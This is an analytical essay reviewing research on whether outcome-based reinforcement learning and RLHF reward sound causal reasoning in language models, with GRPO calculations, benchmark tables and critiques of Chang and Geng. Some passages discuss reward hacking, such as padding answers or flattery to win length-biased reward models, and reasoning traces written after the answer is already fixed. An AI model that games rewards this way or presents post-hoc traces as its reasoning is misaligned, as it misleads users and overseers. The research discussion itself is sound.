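Suppose someone asks a language model whether vitamins improve health, and the correct answer is yes. In one trace, the model infers that vitamins work from the fact that people who take them are healthier. In another, it checks whether income could explain the difference and recalls a randomised trial before reaching the same conclusion. Both traces earn the full reward, so Chang and Geng conclude that training reinforces them equally.

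They call the first trace's mistake Rung Collapse, which means answering a question on one level of Pearl's hierarchy with reasoning from a lower level, such as using P(Y|X) when the question is about P(Y|do(X)). A correct answer from a wrong causal model is a Spurious Success. They define Reward Entrenchment as the process in which rewards for such successes make the language model increasingly committed to its wrong causal model, until circumstances change and it fails.

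Outcome-only reward by definition scores a shortcut and sound causal reasoning equally when both reach the right answer, but this does not by itself show that training entrenches the shortcut. If every trace ends in the right answer, the average reward is the same for any mixture of traces, so its gradient is zero and training changes the mixture only by chance. The reward can make a shortcut more common only while some other traces still end in wrong answers.

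If a shortcut starts out more common than sound reasoning and earns the same reward, training can widen its lead. Suppose 60% of a model's traces take the shortcut, 10% are sound, and 30% are muddled and give the wrong answer. The simplest policy-gradient learner has one adjustable score for each kind of trace. Because the shortcut occurs six times as often as the sound trace, its score at first rises six times as fast. By the time muddled traces have fallen to 1%, about 96% of traces take the shortcut and only 3% are sound. A real language model uses the same weights for all its traces, so the numbers would differ, but training can still shift the balance between two ways of reasoning that earn equal rewards.

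Chang and Geng make a similar claim about pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They argue that this training depends only on observed probabilities, and that a direct effect and a hidden common cause can produce the same probabilities. But the text can include the results of experiments, even though the model has never intervened on anything itself. If vitamins did nothing, for example, articles about vitamin trials would report that.

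### A hundred questions

A reward on final answers favours causal reasoning only if the causal and associational answers differ on some of the training questions. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions about what would happen if someone took some action. If the two answers agree on all 100, a model that reasons causally and one that relies on associations both score 100, so the reward can't favour causal reasoning. If the answers differ on 20 questions, the causal reasoner still scores 100 but the other model scores only 80, so the reward favours causal reasoning.

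A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several traces for each question. It calculates each trace's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that trace. Suppose one trace in ten is causal and the rest take the shortcut. On the 80 questions where the answers agree, every trace is right, so every advantage is zero. On the other 20, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantage is +3 for causal traces and −0.33 for shortcut traces.

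All the pressure towards causal reasoning thus comes from the 20 questions. The model may also change how it reasons about the other 80, depending on whether it can tell the two kinds apart. If all 20 questions mention surveys and the others don't, it may learn to look for common causes only when it sees the word "survey".

The model must also produce some causal traces to begin with. If one trace in a thousand is causal and training samples 16 traces per question, one pass through the 20 questions has a 27% chance of producing at least one causal trace.

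The answer key also has to be right. Suppose its author confused association with causation on k of the 20 questions. The causal reasoner then scores 100 − k and the shortcut 80 + k, so the reward favours the shortcut if k is more than 10. Someone who had only the table that models A and B share could not write a reliable key. But if the author has seen the result of a trial, each reward gives the model a little information about that result. The separation theorem therefore does not carry over directly to RLVR, because the theorem's reward depends only on X and Y, whereas a reward for correct answers also depends on a key that may contain interventional knowledge.

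### Rewards that improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the favourable case into a theorem. Let α be the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, β the chance that an incorrect one does, and p the share of traces that are correct. By a correct trace they mean one that is logically accurate and complete. For large groups of traces, the average advantages under GRPO are

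correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect traces: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If α is greater than β, training on answers alone makes correct traces more common. Chang and Geng's argument covers the case where α equals β, so the two results are compatible. Wen and colleagues also concede that their assumption can fail, because a bias from pre-training may happen to lead to the right answer, and training will then reinforce the bias.

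Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics problems. When only final answers count and each model gets many attempts per problem, the original model catches up with the trained one. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning trace was also correct, and had a smaller language model judge each trace several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them.

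The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the original model could solve within a few attempts. It disappeared on a set that included many physics problems. The results also depend on the judge, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

Competition mathematics suits the theorem unusually well. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so faulty reasoning seldom reaches the correct one by luck. Many causal questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time. This makes β, the probability that faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer, much larger and narrows the gap between α and β.

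Even in mathematics, the improvement was incomplete. When Wen and colleagues reproduced the training, the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the traces behind those answers still contained errors. The formulas suggest this is because all the advantages are zero once every trace in a group ends in the right answer, so training no longer corrects the faulty traces.

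### Training on causal questions

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on causal questions. Each question described a causal graph of ten binary variables, with all its probabilities, and asked for a probability at one of Pearl's three levels of causation. The training set had 8,000 questions for each level. The reward was 0.8 for an answer within 0.01 of the correct distribution and up to 0.2 for the right format.

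This reward can penalize wrong causal reasoning when it leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a question described model B in full, including C, and asked for the chance of staying well when someone sets X to 1. The correct answer would be 0.5. A language model that confused intervention with observation would answer 0.8 and earn only the 0.2 for format. If the question described model A instead, the same wrong reasoning would produce the right answer, 0.8, and earn the full reward. Lu and colleagues excluded questions from their main analysis if the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer, because such questions don't test whether a model reasoned properly.

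They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training a model to state the correct distribution without reasoning. For models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, RLVR did better on questions about association and intervention. It also did better when they tested a model on a different level from the one it trained on. For a model with 3 billion parameters, and for counterfactual questions at every size, supervised fine-tuning did better when training and test questions came from the same level.

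Part of RLVR's advantage probably came simply from having the model reason before answering. Lu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model prompted to reason, with no extra training, beat one of the same size fine-tuned to answer directly. But RLVR also changed the reasoning itself. Another language model examined 80 traces per level before and after training. In models that could already reason fairly well, it found fewer mistakes after training, including fewer cases of confusing intervention with observation. That confusion is a form of Rung Collapse, and RLVR made it less common even though the reward ignored the trace.

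The smallest model changed in the opposite direction. Before training it tried to work through the probabilities step by step and rarely succeeded, but afterward it just stated an answer. Its sound traces were too rare for the reward to reinforce, as in the example where only one trace in a thousand was causal.

Lu and colleagues gave the model the whole graph, so it never had to distinguish a direct effect from a hidden common cause. Their experiment shows that rewarding answers can teach a model to calculate with a known graph, but not that it can teach a model to find the graph or detect when the data don't determine it.

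### Does the trace produce the answer?

A model's reasoning trace and its answer, like an action and an outcome, can be correlated for two reasons. The trace may lead to the answer, or the model's initial processing of the question may determine the answer before the model generates a trace to match. In the second case, the question and that initial processing are a common cause of the trace and the answer, so better-looking traces would be poor evidence of better reasoning.

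Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, separate the two by intervention. They cut the trace off after k of its T tokens (words or parts of words), force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after the full trace. Their measure of causal importance is

(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, the score is zero.

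A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on each of 40 reasoning tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning trace fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the answer was largely settled before the model wrote the trace. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

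Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes and equations and used them to find its answer. On a matrix task, its accuracy improved, but its reasoning traces shrank to vague plans. Training seems to have made the model use its reasoning only on tasks it could not solve otherwise, because the reward did not encourage it elsewhere.

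The causal importance score averages over the whole trace, so it can be low even when the answer depends entirely on one early step. If the decisive step came a tenth of the way through and the model spent the rest checking it, the score would be about a tenth of its maximum. A low score after training may therefore mean that the model reasons early and checks at length. That possibility doesn't explain why training without traces worked just as well on the low-scoring tasks.

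Yu and colleagues found that training on a small number of good traces before RLVR raised both scores. Adding the scores to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy. But neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. A trace would do well on both if it clearly laid out an inference from association to causation and that inference determined the answer.

### Rewarding the steps

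Another remedy is process supervision, which grades each step of the trace, whereas outcome supervision grades only the result. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a second model, a verifier, on those marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8%.

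Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder to learn from. They begin with a record of traces that shows only the total reward for each. A learner looks for a reward for every step such that the steps of each trace add up to its total, and then trains on these estimated rewards. For any policy, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

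H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of traces, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the chance that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in some situation and how often the recorded policy did. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many traces for the same bound. That is a considerable increase, but much smaller than the exponential growth that earlier analyses had suggested. If the new policy takes a step that never occurs in the record, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

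The theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, which limits what it implies for causal reasoning. Suppose a trace reaches the right answer in five steps, one of which is an unjustified leap from association to causation. If each sound step earns one point, the trace should score 4 out of 5, but a check of the final answer gives it full marks. The theorem does not apply to that check because its score isn't the sum of the step scores. If each step is instead rewarded for its contribution to reaching the right answer, the theorem applies, but the leap then counts as a good step whenever it leads to that answer.

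Process supervision can therefore add information that final answers lack, if the grader checks the steps for causal mistakes. Chang and Geng object that models trained to grade steps only check whether each step is consistent with the previous one, and so can't detect Rung Collapse. That may be true of graders trained on mathematics, but a grader could also mark down a step that ignores an obvious common cause.

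### Rewards learned from human preferences

For most requests to a language model there is no answer key. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The usual formula gives each answer a score r, and sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at

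1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The reward model learns from passive data, so hidden common causes can mislead it. Suppose thorough answers are longer and people like thoroughness, but padding has no effect on their approval. Thoroughness is then a common cause of length and approval. If people choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a reward model that relies on length alone will score it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The language model controls the length of its answers, so it can gain the extra 0.85 by padding them without making readers any happier.

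An agent that experiments in the real environment would discover this mistake. The language model can't, because it learns only how the reward model scores answers, no matter how many lengths it tries. Somebody would have to collect new human judgments of padded answers to discover it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent such errors. Some earlier methods correct only for length. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise a reward model for depending on any feature the developer specifies, such as flattery of the user, but the developer has to think of the feature first.

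Yang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need such a list. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first, which they call causal. A penalty limits how much information this part can hold. Another network is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models. They report more accurate reward models, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

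The method cannot guarantee that the part it labels "causal" is causal, because it still learns from the same preference data. If length helps to predict people's choices, the second network can use it, so training tends to move length out of the "non-causal" part. Only the limit on information keeps length out of the "causal" part, and that limit works best when length adds little to the information the model already has about the answer's quality. If thoroughness is hard to recognise and length is easy, the method could keep length instead of thoroughness.

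### Asking a model to think again

Chang and Geng's own tests of language models involve no reward training. They gave six models 1,360 short scenarios from a benchmark called CausalT5K, each with a causal claim that the model had to accept or reject. The benchmark's designers chose scenarios for which the associational answer is wrong. Chang and Geng then tried two replies to each model's wrong answers. In one, they asked "Are you sure this is correct?" and told the model to reconsider the causal link. In the other, a causal critique, they pointed out a problem such as an overlooked common cause.

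| | Wrong at first | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after causal critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |

The figures for Claude come from only 12 questions. Chang and Geng emphasise the last two models, which seldom changed their minds when asked only whether they were sure but usually did after a causal critique. They take this as evidence that feedback on outcomes can't correct causal reasoning.

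But "Are you sure?" contains no information about the outcome, since a person could say it after a right answer too. The causal critique contained a great deal. It began by telling the model that its earlier evaluation was incorrect, which gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question, and then quoted the benchmark's own explanation of why. Chang and Geng acknowledge that these conditions were favourable, and in April 2026 they tested the ingredients separately. In some conditions a judge, GPT-4o, wrote the critique without seeing the correct answer:

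| Reply to the model | GPT-4 Turbo corrected | GPT-5.2 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 93.8% |
| Told it was wrong, no critique | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Told it was wrong, benchmark's critique | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Judge's causal critique | 55.9% | 93.1% |
| Judge's critique without causal terms | 34.5% | 92.1% |
| Told it was wrong, judge's causal critique | 84.7% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected 82% of its errors when told only that it was wrong. This outcome feedback accounts for most of the difference in the first experiment. The judge's causal critique alone did hardly better than asking "Are you sure?".

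When told they were wrong without explanation, both models also abandoned about 30% of their correct answers. The judge's causal critique had a clear advantage here, as it led neither model to abandon any of the roughly 50 correct answers that Chang and Geng tested. The benchmark may partly explain this too. If the associational answer is usually to accept the claim, the correct answer is usually to reject it, and a critique that makes a model more sceptical will rarely make it abandon a correct answer.

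A separate comparison on GPT-4 Turbo's 170 errors is more favourable to causal critique. Causal critique corrected 64% of them without access to the answers, compared with 53% for "Are you sure?". Another model's assessment found associational reasoning in 4% of the traces afterwards, compared with 27%.

The results for GPT-5.2 are hard to interpret. In February it got 3.7% of the questions wrong, but in April, with the same prompt and scoring, it got about 99% wrong. The share of its errors that it corrected when asked "Are you sure?" rose from 24.5% to 93.8%. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so a 99% error rate points to a systematic error. Chang and Geng suggest that the provider may have changed the model behind the same name, and advise against comparing the two runs. But the claim that GPT-5.2 resists simple questioning depends on the February run, which had only about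 50 errors.

They also tested whether their causal reasoning score can identify correct answers. The score compares the causal links in a trace with those that the learner's log supports. For each of 132 questions, they chose the attempt with the highest score. With GPT-4o, 79.5% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 81.1% when choosing at random. The other three models also showed no reliable gain under the same settings, although for most of them, choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have done clearly better.

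Chang and Geng take this as evidence that reasoning quality and answer correctness are independent, as they think their theorem predicts. They also mention that the score may contain no useful signal, which fits their benchmark better. They chose CausalT5K because, in their view, only a model that reasons about interventions can answer its questions correctly. If so, a valid measure of causal reasoning should distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A reward for correct answers would also penalise the associational shortcut every time, so the benchmark would be a poor example of questions where outcome rewards fail.

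The question format also limits what we can learn from the traces. The prompts ask for "yes" or "no" before an explanation, so the visible explanation can't have influenced the answer. It may describe the reasoning that led to the answer, or the model may have composed a justification afterwards.

Chang and Geng also tested some models on questions about interventions from CLadder, an older benchmark by other researchers. On 500 questions, split evenly between yes and no answers, GPT-5.4-nano got 52.4% right, GPT-3.5 Turbo 53.8%, GPT-4 Turbo 62.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.9%. They attribute GPT-5.4-nano's low score to Reward Entrenchment, but it scored only 1.4 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, well within the margin of error of about four points. GPT-5.4-nano is also a small model and had to answer before explaining, so its score is weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do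 when they reason first.
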